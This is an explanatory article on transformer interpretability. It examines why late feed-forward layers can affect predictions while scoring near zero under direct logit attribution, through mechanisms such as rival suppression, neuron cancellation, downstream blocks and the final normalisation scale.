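# Why late feed-forward layers can change a transformer's prediction without showing up in direct logit attribution

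## What direct logit attribution counts and what it leaves out

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It passes one vector per token through a stack of attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Attention blocks carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward blocks, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each position separately. To explain a particular prediction, researchers need a way to measure how much each block contributed to it. Direct logit attribution (DLA) is one of the methods that need the least compute. It takes the vector that one block produced and calculates how much that vector, on its own, raises or lowers the score of a chosen token.

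An MLP block near the end of the network sometimes scores close to zero under direct logit attribution (DLA), yet deleting its output changes the prediction. There are four proposed explanations. Researchers may have misread the score, and the block's contribution was visible all along. The block may act through the rescaling step just before the output. Later blocks may translate its output into a form that DLA measures. Or later blocks may use its output to compute something new. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing exactly what DLA adds up.

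### Blocks that add to a running sum

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of its residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. This vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. Each block takes the current vector as input, computes a new vector of the same length, and adds it to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes blocks as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, and later work has kept these terms. Blocks read by matrix multiplication and write by addition.

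An addition cannot overwrite anything. Once a block has written a vector, that vector stays in the sum for the rest of the pass, unless a later block happens to write its negative. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons, whose input and output weights pointed in nearly opposite directions.)

An attention block consists of several heads. At a given position, each head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix and adds it to the stream. Only attention heads move information between positions.

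An MLP block works in three steps. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, which gives one number for each of the block's neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It applies a nonlinear function to each number, and the result is the neuron's activation. Then it multiplies the activations by an output matrix. Since each neuron has its own fixed row in that matrix, the vector that the block adds, the MLP write, is a weighted sum:

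m = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_k w_k

where n₁ is the first neuron's activation and w₁ its output vector. The output vectors never change after training. Only the activations depend on the text.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that everything except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so one can fold it into the next matrix in advance. That leaves only the division by a single number S, the normalisation scale, which differs from input to input and is proportional to the length of the final vector (for LayerNorm, the length after subtracting the mean).

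The model then multiplies the normalised stream by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's column is that token's logit, its raw score. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often centre the logits by subtracting their average.

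### Dividing a logit among the writes

Call the final residual stream r. It is the embedding e plus everything that the L attention blocks and L MLP blocks wrote at that position:

r = e + a₁ + m₁ + … + a_L + m_L

Let u_t be the unembedding column of token t, with the gains folded in. Leaving aside constants from biases, the logit of t is (r · u_t) / S. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits:

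logit_t = (e · u_t)/S + (a₁ · u_t)/S + (m₁ · u_t)/S + … + (m_L · u_t)/S

Each term is the DLA score of one write. For an MLP write m, the score is (m · u_t)/S, which splits in the same way into one score per neuron, n₁(w₁ · u_t)/S and so on. To compare two competing tokens, Ferrando and colleagues subtract a component's score on one from its score on the other, which shows which token the component favours.

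The shares add up to the logit exactly, because S is the number the model divided by on that run. But S depends on r, and so on every write in r. Without m, the model would have divided by a different number, which would have changed every other component's share too. DLA holds S at its actual value. It correctly divides up the logit from that run, but it predicts what would happen without m only if S and all the later writes stay the same.

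A model without normalisation avoids half of this problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, splits the predictions of one such model, a one-layer transformer, into three paths: straight from the input, through attention, and through the MLP. When completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The top token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation to which all three paths give a fairly high score. Someone who looked only at the MLP's top token would miss the MLP's contribution to that prediction.

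DLA divides up logits, but people usually care about probabilities, which the softmax computes from the logits of all tokens together. A write can therefore have a DLA score of exactly zero on the correct token and still make that token less likely by raising another token's logit. A block's total score can also be near zero because some of its neurons raise a token's logit and others lower it by about the same amount. Both effects are direct and appear in DLA scores, the first in the scores for other tokens and the second in the scores for single neurons.

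Researchers still use DLA routinely, often without the normalisation. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used it to find attention heads through which a user's text contributed more to the next token than a conflicting system instruction did. When they scaled those heads' inputs up or down, compliance with the system instruction rose from under 18% to up to 92% in controlled tests. Ignoring S does little harm when comparing contributions at one position, because they all have the same divisor. The result is evidence that direct scores can pick out useful targets among attention heads, but not about how much an MLP does by other routes.

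### The logit lens

DLA is easy to confuse with a related and slightly older method, the logit lens. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's final unembedding to the whole residual stream after each layer, as though the network had ended there. The resulting predictions mostly made sense and moved towards the final one layer by layer, often coming close to it well before the last layer.

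The lens covers everything the model has written up to some layer, whereas DLA covers a single write. They also use different divisors. The lens normalises each intermediate stream by that stream's own length, while DLA always uses the final S. With one common divisor, a block's DLA score would exactly equal the difference between the lens readings before and after it. Separate divisors break this equality. For example, a block that only lengthens the stream, in directions that W_U barely picks up, shrinks every logit in the next lens reading while its own DLA score stays near zero.

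Elhage and colleagues presented their approach as a step beyond the logit lens. They argued that because the residual stream is a sum of many outputs, it is natural to multiply out the weights and connect each part of the sum to the logits separately. The two names are no longer used consistently. The note on the tiny model describes its three-path split as the logit lens applied to each path, and other authors use "logit lens" for the unembedding of a single block's output. With any paper, it is safest to check which vector was multiplied by W_U and what it was divided by.

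The original post warned that a network could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer before doing anything else. All the information would survive, but the unembedding would turn the intermediate vectors into nonsense. The warning applies to both methods. nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 mostly does not rotate its vectors this way because residual connections make it easy to leave a vector as it is, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, so particular layers or directions could be exceptions.

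### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers find out what a write does, as opposed to its share of the logit, by changing it and observing the model's output. Replacing a component's output is called ablation. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on unrelated text (a resample ablation). *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the three quantities that researchers can then measure, which come from the theory of causal inference.

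- The total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher replaces the write and lets everything downstream recompute.
- The direct effect is the change when the researcher replaces the write but resets every later component, and the normalisation scale, to its original value.
- The indirect effect is the change that arrives by way of the later components and the scale. To measure it, one puts the original write back and gives everything downstream the values it took after the ablation.

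When the scale S is fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect, because the logit is linear in all the writes. When S changes, the total also includes a small extra term, the component's own change multiplied by the change in 1/S. For simplicity, the accounting below counts the whole difference between the total and direct effects as indirect.

Apart from its sign, DLA equals the direct effect of replacing m by zero. With everything else frozen, that replacement lowers the logit of t by exactly (m · u_t)/S. Any other replacement adds its own score back to the logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that for attention heads this added score is near zero when the replacement comes from unrelated text. It may not be near zero for an MLP block, because the block's average output can itself favour some tokens over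 others.

The indirect effect of ablating a component is the difference between R(a) and R at the replacement value, where a is the component's output and R is all the computation after it. Measuring it takes a second run of the model. In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) writes the logits as W_U a + W_U R(a) and calls the first term the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. The algebra is correct apart from omitting LayerNorm, but R(a) also contains whatever the later blocks would have written without a.

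McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of every attention and MLP block in Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model with its total effect, measured by ablation. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. The two measures disagreed in most layers but were better correlated in the late ones, as expected, since few blocks remain there to react. Where they disagreed, the direct effect was usually high and the effect of ablation weak. A late MLP with a low direct effect and a strong ablation effect is therefore not typical in that model, at least for the logit of the model's top token, the only quantity they tracked.

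### The exact accounting for one ablated MLP

Suppose a researcher ablates one MLP write at the position where the model makes its prediction. The write changes by Δm. The later MLP blocks receive a different input and change their writes, and so do the later attention blocks. The final stream goes from r to r′ and the scale from S to S′. Rushing and Nanda worked out the resulting change in a logit for attention heads, and the same algebra holds for an MLP:

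Δlogit_t = own direct change + changes in the direct effects of later MLPs + changes in the direct effects of later attention blocks + scale term

The first three terms all use the original scale S. The own direct change is (Δm · u_t)/S, and the next two are sums of the same form, one entry for each later block. The scale term is what is left, and it has a closed form:

scale term = (S/S′ − 1) × (r′ · u_t)/S

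We get this term by unembedding the new final stream with the old divisor, S, and multiplying the result by the fraction by which changing the divisor to S′ stretches it. If the ablation shortens the stream, S′ is smaller than S and the term pushes every centred logit further from zero; if it lengthens the stream, the logits shrink.

DLA may capture only a small part of a block's effect. Suppose ablating a block lowers the correct token's logit by 1.0. Losing the block's own write accounts for 0.1 of the drop, later MLPs that now write less towards the token for 0.3, later heads for 0.5, and the change in the normalization scale for 0.1. The block's DLA score is 0.1, which correctly measures its own write but leaves out the other 0.9. These other changes may instead raise the logit and cancel most of the drop from losing the block's own write, an effect Rushing and Nanda call self-repair.

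The four terms sort an effect by where it enters the logits, but they don't trace how it got there. A later MLP's output may change because the ablated vector is missing from its input, or because an attention block in between changed its output. Distinguishing these two causes requires path patching, which alters a component's output along one chosen route and leaves the other routes unchanged.

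### What can follow from a score of zero

A write to the residual stream that is orthogonal to every unembedding direction has a DLA score of zero for every token in the vocabulary, so the first of the four terms vanishes under zero ablation. Such a write can affect the prediction at its own position only through a later block or through the normalization scale.

A direction in the residual stream is rarely exactly orthogonal to every column of W_U. The largest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and a stream of only 1,600 dimensions, and there is no reason to expect so many columns to be orthogonal to the same direction. LayerNorm creates one exception, because subtracting the mean removes the direction in which all entries are equal. But every block applies the same subtraction to its input, so a write in that direction doesn't affect later layers either. The directions of interest are those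 that W_U maps to almost zero, which make up its effective null space.

For the final MLP the accounting becomes very short. No block follows it, so the second and third terms are zero. Elhage and colleagues noted that each neuron in this block acts on the logits through a simple linear map, the product of its output weights and W_U. DLA computes exactly that map. The only thing missing is the scale, and Rushing and Nanda's formula for a component with nothing downstream covers the whole effect:

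Δlogit_t = (S/S′) × (own direct change) + (S/S′ − 1) × logit_t

If a component's own direct change to the logits is zero for every token, its only remaining direct effect is to multiply all the logits by a common factor, which makes the model more or less confident. Biases aside, this cannot change the order of the tokens, so the top choice stays the same, but the effect on probabilities need not be tiny. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, two tokens are 10 logits apart and the factor is 1.02. The gap widens by 0.2 logits, which multiplies the odds between the tokens by about 1.2. Entropy neurons, which specialise in this rescaling, sit in the final layer and write mostly into the effective null space.

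Therefore, if removing the final MLP changes the top token, part of that effect must appear in the MLP's direct scores, either for the token being inspected or for the token competing with it.

An earlier MLP can also affect predictions at other positions in the text. McGrath and colleagues observe that only components at the predicting position have a direct effect on the prediction. Whatever an MLP writes at an earlier position must first pass through at least one attention head. DLA then credits the contribution to the head and gives the MLP no score for the later prediction, however much the head depended on it. Ablating an MLP at all positions at once therefore mixes this effect with the MLP's effect at the predicting position. Comparing the result with a DLA score taken at one position will overstate what the score missed at that position.

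### The same omission as a derivative

Calculus gives a compact statement of what DLA leaves out between a late write and the end of the stack. Each block turns the stream z into z + B(z), where B is the block's own computation, including the normalisation at its input. Nudge z slightly by δ. The stream after the block moves by δ + Jδ, where J is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. In other words the nudge passes through the matrix I + J, with I the identity. If n blocks follow the MLP, the final residual stream moves by

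(I + J_n)(I + J_{n−1}) … (I + J₁) δ

Multiplying out the brackets gives I, plus each J alone, plus the products of two Js, and so on up to the product of all n. Each term is one route for the nudge, which either bypasses or goes through each block. Elhage and colleagues use the same expansion to turn a product of layers into a sum of paths. DLA keeps only the first term, I, in which the nudge bypasses every block.

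When two layers remain, each with one attention and one MLP block, there are 16 terms, and DLA counts one of them. For an MLP with 11 layers after it, there are more than four million. The number of terms does not determine their size, however. If the Jacobians are small, the identity term dominates and DLA is a good guide to a write's effect. But if some J_k strongly amplifies a direction that W_U maps to almost nothing, a write in that direction can have a large effect despite a low DLA score.

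A toy model illustrates how the omitted terms can matter. Elhage and colleagues trained a two-layer model with only attention blocks and found that paths through two successive heads contributed little when all attention weights were fixed at their recorded values. Yet the same model contained induction heads, second-layer heads that attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. These heads rely on a first-layer head that records, at each position, which token came before. The first-layer head's output changes where the second-layer heads attend, and an analysis that freezes the attention weights leaves out that effect. The full Jacobian of an attention block includes both the change in what a head copies and the change in where it attends.

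The final normalisation adds one more factor. For a small change δ in the final stream, the logit of t moves by approximately

(δ · u_t)/S − logit_t × (δ · r)/(r · r)

(with the means subtracted first, in a LayerNorm model). The first part is the DLA score of the change. The second is the effect of the scale, which depends on how far δ points along the existing stream, r. A small change at right angles to r does not change the scale, and one exactly along r has no effect on any logit, whatever its DLA scores, because the two parts cancel.

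All of this holds only for small changes. Ablation removes an entire write, which is a large enough change to switch neurons on or off and shift attention weights, so the Jacobians at the starting point may describe the result badly. The four-term accounting also works for large changes because it compares two complete runs of the model, but it gives only the totals for each later block and doesn't describe the matrices in between.

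## The view that late MLPs mostly write what the unembedding reads

The simplest of the four explanations is that late MLP blocks write mostly along directions that W_U turns into token scores. On this view, when a block has a low DLA score but a large effect, the effect is usually direct and would show up if DLA scored the right token or neuron. Late blocks might be expected to write this way because few later blocks can use their output, and none can use the final MLP's.

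### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Most of the evidence for this view traces back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They described each neuron as a small memory, with its input weights as the key and its output vector as the value. They conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that the matching value favours the tokens that tend to come next.

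"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested the keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For ten keys in each layer, the researchers found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that most activated the key's neuron, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the openings often just shared a last word. From layer 10 upwards, they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

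For the values, they multiplied each output vector by the unembedding and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. The match rate rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random token. One neuron in layer 15 responded to phrases like "owing in large" and had "part" as its top token, which was the next word in 92% of its 50 strongest examples.

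A rate of 3.5% is thousands of times better than chance, but it still leaves most late neurons unmatched. The test was strict because it allowed only one token and one text per neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used a looser test in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, checking only whether a value's 30 highest-scoring tokens had something in common. For one GPT-2 value, these tokens included "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Annotators found themes covering 55% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 37% in a 12-layer GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread.

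They also picked ten GPT-2 values that promoted words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations high while the model continued prompts chosen to provoke abuse. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. The tokens that a value promotes are therefore a usable guide to its effect. But later blocks could still respond to the change, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect reached the unembedding directly.

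Recent work still builds on this account. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for editing facts in language models that lists the top ten tokens before and after each MLP update, along with the most active values. When GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, was given the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", "Cape" (probably the start of "Cape Town") entered the list at layer 39 and "South" reached first place at layer 42. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the original neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into more readable parts, and finds the neurons nearly as interpretable. However, a neuron can be interpretable because it responds to an obvious pattern and still write in a direction that the unembedding doesn't read.

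*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines prompts that rule out one answer, and finds that MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 write features whose top tokens belong to the remaining concept. But it selected those MLPs by how much they contributed along a logit direction, so it would have missed any that wrote in other directions instead.

The broadest new evidence comes from *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin trained a 12-layer model based on the GPT-2 small design, scored every MLP neuron and attention channel (one of the 64 numbers a head computes at each position) on 1.5 million predictions, and looked for components that were repeatedly among the strongest direct contributors. Only one or two percent of the neurons in the first layers qualified, compared with about half by layer 8 and 95% in the last layer. The tokens a component promoted usually belonged together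 grammatically, like first names or units of measurement.

Oskin then deleted components one at a time. Deleting a component credited with under 5% of the push towards a token lowered that token's logit by about 0.33, while deleting one credited with over 15% lowered it by more than 2. The correlation between credit and the size of the drop was 0.60. This is good evidence that writes visible to direct logit attribution matter, but it is little evidence about invisible ones, because the comparison included only components with direct credit.

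### How a visible write can score zero

If late MLPs write token scores, the usual explanation for one that has a large effect but a DLA score of zero is that the researcher scored only the correct token. For example, suppose a model has three possible output tokens. Without the MLP's write, the correct token has a logit of 2 and the other two have logits of 1, so softmax gives the correct token a probability of e²/(e² + 2e) = 0.576. The write lowers the other two logits by 1 and leaves the correct token's logit unchanged. This raises the correct token's probability to e²/(e² + 2) = 0.787, but the write's DLA score on that token is zero.

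The write's scores are 0 on the target and −1 on each of the two rivals. Two common calculations show that the write favours the target. Centring subtracts the mean score, −2/3, which gives the target +2/3 and each rival −1/3. The other calculation subtracts a rival's score from the target's, which gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

The two corrections can give different results with a vocabulary of realistic size. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens, but the target and the same two rivals hold almost all the probability. The table shows how four writes would score, with the normalisation scale held fixed.

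| What the write does | Target's score | Target's centred score | Target minus rival | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the two rivals by 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.576 → 0.787 |
| Lowers every token but the target by 1 | 0 | about 1 | 1 | 0.576 → 0.787 |
| Raises the target and both rivals by 1 | 1 | about 1 | 0 | stays at 0.576 |
| Raises every token by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | stays at 0.576 |

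Centring the logits reveals a change that affects most of the vocabulary, but not one that affects only a couple of close rival tokens, because two tokens hardly move an average over 50,000 tokens. The logit difference reveals both kinds of change if the researcher picks the right rival.

A better measure weights each token by its probability. If a write is small and its score on token v is s_v, the log probability of the target t changes by approximately

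s_t − (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the tokens' probabilities and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For the write that lowers two rivals, each of which starts with a probability of 0.212, the formula gives 0.42. The true change is 0.31, because the rivals matter less as they fall. To get the exact figure, one can subtract the write's scores from all the logits and apply softmax again, which doesn't require another run of the model.

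The formula also shows that a token gains probability only if its score is above the probability-weighted average. A token with a score of 1 becomes less likely relative to tokens that score 2. Geva and colleagues therefore oversimplify in the 2022 paper when they say that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative score lowers it.

Some writes are hard to see because they change many tokens' logits by a small amount each. Suppose the target holds half the probability and 10,000 other tokens share the rest equally. A write that lowers each of the others by half a logit raises the target from 0.50 to 0.62. A list of the write's highest- or lowest-scoring tokens would look unremarkable, because the other tokens all have the same small score and need not share a theme. In this case the centred score does show the effect, with a value of about 0.5.

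Writes that promote tokens can be diffuse too. Oskin compared the direction of each contributing component's write with the direction that would best promote the predicted token. The typical cosine was 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match, but the sum of the contributions had a cosine of 0.45. Few of these components promoted the predicted token above all others, so a researcher who reads only the top token of each write will miss most of the contributions to the prediction.

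A method can include the indirect routes that DLA omits and still overlook the suppression of competing tokens. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry the target's unembedding vector backwards through the network to estimate each component's direct and indirect contributions together. On a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, keeping only the highest-ranked components raised that name's probability above 140% of its normal value. The probability fell again as they restored components that worked against the name. They attribute part of this ranking error to scoring logits, which misses what the target gains when competing logits fall.

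### How often late MLPs suppress rivals

Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that when an MLP changed the model's top token, the new top token was rarely the one that the MLP's own output ranked first. They suspected that MLPs often change the prediction by suppressing the old top token, which lets another candidate take its place.

Geva and colleagues' 2022 results, however, suggested that tokens lose first place because other tokens rise past them. They looked at the ten largest neuron writes in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token moved into first place and stayed there, the highest of the ten scores it received averaged 8.5. When a token lost first place, the highest averaged 4.0 and the mean of the ten was close to zero.

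The last two layers were an exception because some of their large writes had strongly negative scores for the leading token. The 2022 paper traces the extreme scores to under 2% of the values, including a group in the upper layers that favours rare tokens. Token frequency neurons, which shift predictions towards or away from common words, have a similar effect. These are raw scores, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the leading token lost probability.

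*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests a related conjecture, that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 suppress the wrong answer. It patches MLP outputs from a run that favours one answer into a run that favours the other, and tracks the log probabilities of both answers. No single late MLP suppressed the wrong answer as much as expected. In the layers that mattered most, patching changed the right answer's log probability more than the wrong one's, which the paper interprets as evidence that these layers promote the right answer.

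That last inference is weaker than it looks, because when two answers hold nearly all the probability, their log probabilities can't distinguish promoting one from suppressing the other. Suppose the wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and the right one with 0.1. Raising the right answer's logit by 0.1 increases its log probability by about 0.09 and reduces the wrong answer's by about 0.01. Lowering the wrong answer's logit by 0.1 has the same effect on both. The answer that starts with the lower probability always shows the larger change. Changes in the separate logits, measured against the rest of the vocabulary, would distinguish promotion from suppression.

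Oskin searched for suppression in six models, using pairs of positions where the last four tokens were identical but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. In at least 95% of the pairs, the components' total contribution to the losing token was still positive. It lost because components promoted the winning token more strongly. Deleting eight of the components that promoted the winning token changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs. Deleting the eight that most strongly suppressed the losing token made the model predict it in only 8% to 26%, and Oskin reports that the same deletion would have helped any other token as much. In the negation study, the tokens that MLP features promoted fitted the concept, but the tokens they demoted were mostly uninterpretable.

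These results support the claim that late MLPs write token scores, but they weaken the claim that misread scores explain why some blocks have a large effect despite a DLA score of zero. If late MLPs mostly promote the predicted token, their DLA scores on it should be positive. Hidden suppression of rival tokens can explain some of the zero-scoring blocks, but probably not most of them.

### Neurons that cancel

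A block's score can also be low because its neurons' contributions offset each other. In the 2020 study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the top token of the block's total output was not the top token of any single neuron. Whole outputs were also harder to interpret than single values. When Geva and colleagues showed annotators the top tokens for each in GPT-2, themes other than punctuation and common function words covered 12% of the tokens for whole outputs and 37% for single values.

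Oskin measured the cancellation across all components, including attention. In the main model, the contributions against the predicted token added up to about twenty times the net contribution in its favour. Because so much cancels, 53 components, starting with the strongest, were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute contributions.

Cancellation between neurons can explain why single neurons matter in a block with a score near zero, but not why deleting the entire block changes the prediction. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the target's logit and another in the same block subtracts 3, so the block scores zero. Deleting either neuron directly changes the target's logit by 3, but deleting the whole block removes both and has no direct effect on that logit. If deleting the block still changes the prediction, the block must have direct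 effects on other tokens or work by another route.

### Late layers can also get too much credit

Even where DLA detects late writes, it can overstate how much they matter. In Oskin's main model, components in the later half of the stack received about twice as much direct credit as those in the earlier half. Yet deleting the 16 top contributors from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% changed by deleting the top 16 from the earlier half. Oskin had already centred the scores by subtracting the average unembedding column, so a shift common to all tokens can't explain this mismatch.

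Part of the mismatch may come from DLA giving the earlier half too little credit, since early components have more indirect effects for it to leave out. But DLA also gives some components too much direct credit in absolute terms. When Oskin deleted the strongest contributors from anywhere in the model, the target's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their scores. The remaining components made up the difference, which is the self-repair Rushing and Nanda described.

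Close rivals probably contribute too. One last-layer neuron in Oskin's examples has "have", "has" and "had" as its top three tokens. When the model predicts "have", centring over the vocabulary leaves almost all of the neuron's contribution to that word's logit, even though the neuron also raises the logits of its likeliest competitors. Deleting the neuron lowers all three logits, so "have" may remain the top prediction. This is the third write in the table above, which has a high centred score but no advantage over the nearest rival.

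The comparison covers half the network and includes attention channels as well as neurons. Oskin also notes that models trained by others don't always show the same pattern. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that DLA can only underestimate a component's effect.

### Effects that remain after centring

The view that little is hidden can be tested on any block. Subtracting the write's scores on every token in the vocabulary from the model's logits and applying softmax gives the probabilities the model would produce without the write if the direct effect were the only one. This calculation accounts for every rival token, however the write is spread, and includes any cancellation between the block's neurons. If the view is right, these probabilities should be close to those the model produces when it is run again with the block deleted.

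If the two sets of probabilities roughly agree, the block's direct scores account for most of the effect, and the original score was the wrong one to look at. If deleting the block changes the probabilities much more than its direct scores predict, choosing a different target or centring the scores differently won't explain the difference. The rest of the effect must come through the normalisation scale or later blocks.

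## The view that late MLPs act through the final normalisation

An MLP's output can change every logit even if W_U maps that output to nearly zero, because adding it changes the length of the residual stream, and the final normalisation divides by that length.

A toy model has a residual stream with three dimensions, a final RMSNorm and two tokens. Token A's logit is the first entry of the normalised stream and token B's is the second. Neither logit uses the third entry. If the stream is (3, 1, 0) before the last MLP write, its root mean square is √((9 + 1 + 0)/3) = 1.83. The logits are then 1.64 and 0.55, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.749.

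Now the MLP writes (0, 0, 4). Its DLA score is zero for both tokens because its first two entries are zero. But the stream becomes (3, 1, 4), whose root mean square is √(26/3) = 2.94. The logits shrink to 1.02 and 0.34, and A's probability falls to 0.664, though A is still the top token. The entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, rises from 0.56 to 0.64. The maximum for two tokens is 0.69.

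The write has divided both logits by 1.61. Raising the temperature has the same effect, because it divides all logits by a larger number before the softmax. If the model samples its next token from these probabilities, it will now produce B about a third of the time instead of a quarter.

A write like this can also make the model more confident, depending on what the stream already contains. Adding a write m to the stream r changes its squared length by 2(r · m) + m · m. The second term is always positive, but the first is negative when m points against r. All four writes in this table have a DLA score of zero for both tokens.

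| Stream before | Write | Stream after | A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | (3, 1, 4) | 0.749 → 0.664 |
| (3, 1, −4) | (0, 0, 4) | (3, 1, 0) | 0.664 → 0.749 |
| (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.4) | (3, 1, 0.4) | 0.749 → 0.748 |
| (3, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 0.4) | (3, 1, 4.4) | 0.664 → 0.655 |

The last two rows use the same small write, which has several times more effect on a stream that already has a large third entry. A network that always kept a large component in such a direction could therefore adjust its confidence with small writes.

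### Neurons with large weights and little effect on the logits

Real models contain neurons that resemble the MLP in this example. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, ran GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on 100 factual prompts. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the layer's 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had unusually long output vectors, yet unembedding those vectors gave fairly flat distributions over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by changing the neurons' activations.

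In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) came across the same kind of neuron by looking for large weights, because a neuron that keeps large weights despite weight decay is probably useful. In a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th largest weights had the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. It was in the last layer, where a neuron can affect only the logits.

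Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at larger and larger values and compared the results with those for 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. The normalisation scale rose sharply and the output's entropy rose with it, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They named it an entropy neuron. They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector pointed in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Raising that neuron's activation lowered both the scale and the entropy.

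This evidence had two gaps. Forcing a neuron to an artificial value shows what effects it can have, which may differ from its effects on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation also lowered the entropy instead of raising it. One possible explanation, shown in the second row of the table, is that the stream already points against the neuron's output vector, so a larger activation at first shortens the stream. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open, saying the true mechanism might be more complicated.

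Most of the evidence for the normalisation account comes from Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They began with the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a stream of 768 dimensions. For each neuron, they measured the length of its output vector w and a quantity they called LogitVar:

LogitVar(w) = the variance, over all tokens t, of (w · u_t) / (‖w‖ ‖u_t‖)

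where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The expression inside the variance is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output vector and a token's unembedding column. Because it is a cosine, a long vector doesn't get a higher LogitVar just for being long. They took the variance because a shift common to all logits has no effect.

Six neurons stood out for having long output vectors and very low LogitVar. But LogitVar counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so, like centring, it can miss a strong effect on a few likely tokens. Finding these neurons was therefore only a first step towards showing that they work through the scale.

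### The effective null space of the unembedding

Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find out where these neurons write. This method splits the stream into perpendicular directions, one for each dimension, and assigns each direction a number called its singular value. Before the division by S, a write of length 1 along a direction changes the vector of all the logits by a length equal to that direction's singular value. In the toy model, the third axis has a singular value of zero.

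In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of W_U drop sharply to almost zero near the 755th of the 768 directions. This is surprising, because W_U maps these directions to 50,257 tokens and could give every one of them a noticeable effect. Stolfo and colleagues treated the 12 directions with the smallest singular values as the effective null space and found that all six neurons write almost entirely into it.

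None of this comes from the direction that LayerNorm removes, because Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the mean from every neuron's output vector before the analysis.

They then gave each neuron a score, ρ, for how much of its output vector lies in the effective null space:

ρ = ‖the part of w in the effective null space‖ / ‖w‖

A score of 1 means that the neuron writes only to the null space. A random vector would score about √(12/768), or 0.125. Since ρ is a ratio of lengths, a neuron with a score of 0.9 has 81% of its output vector's squared length in the null space.

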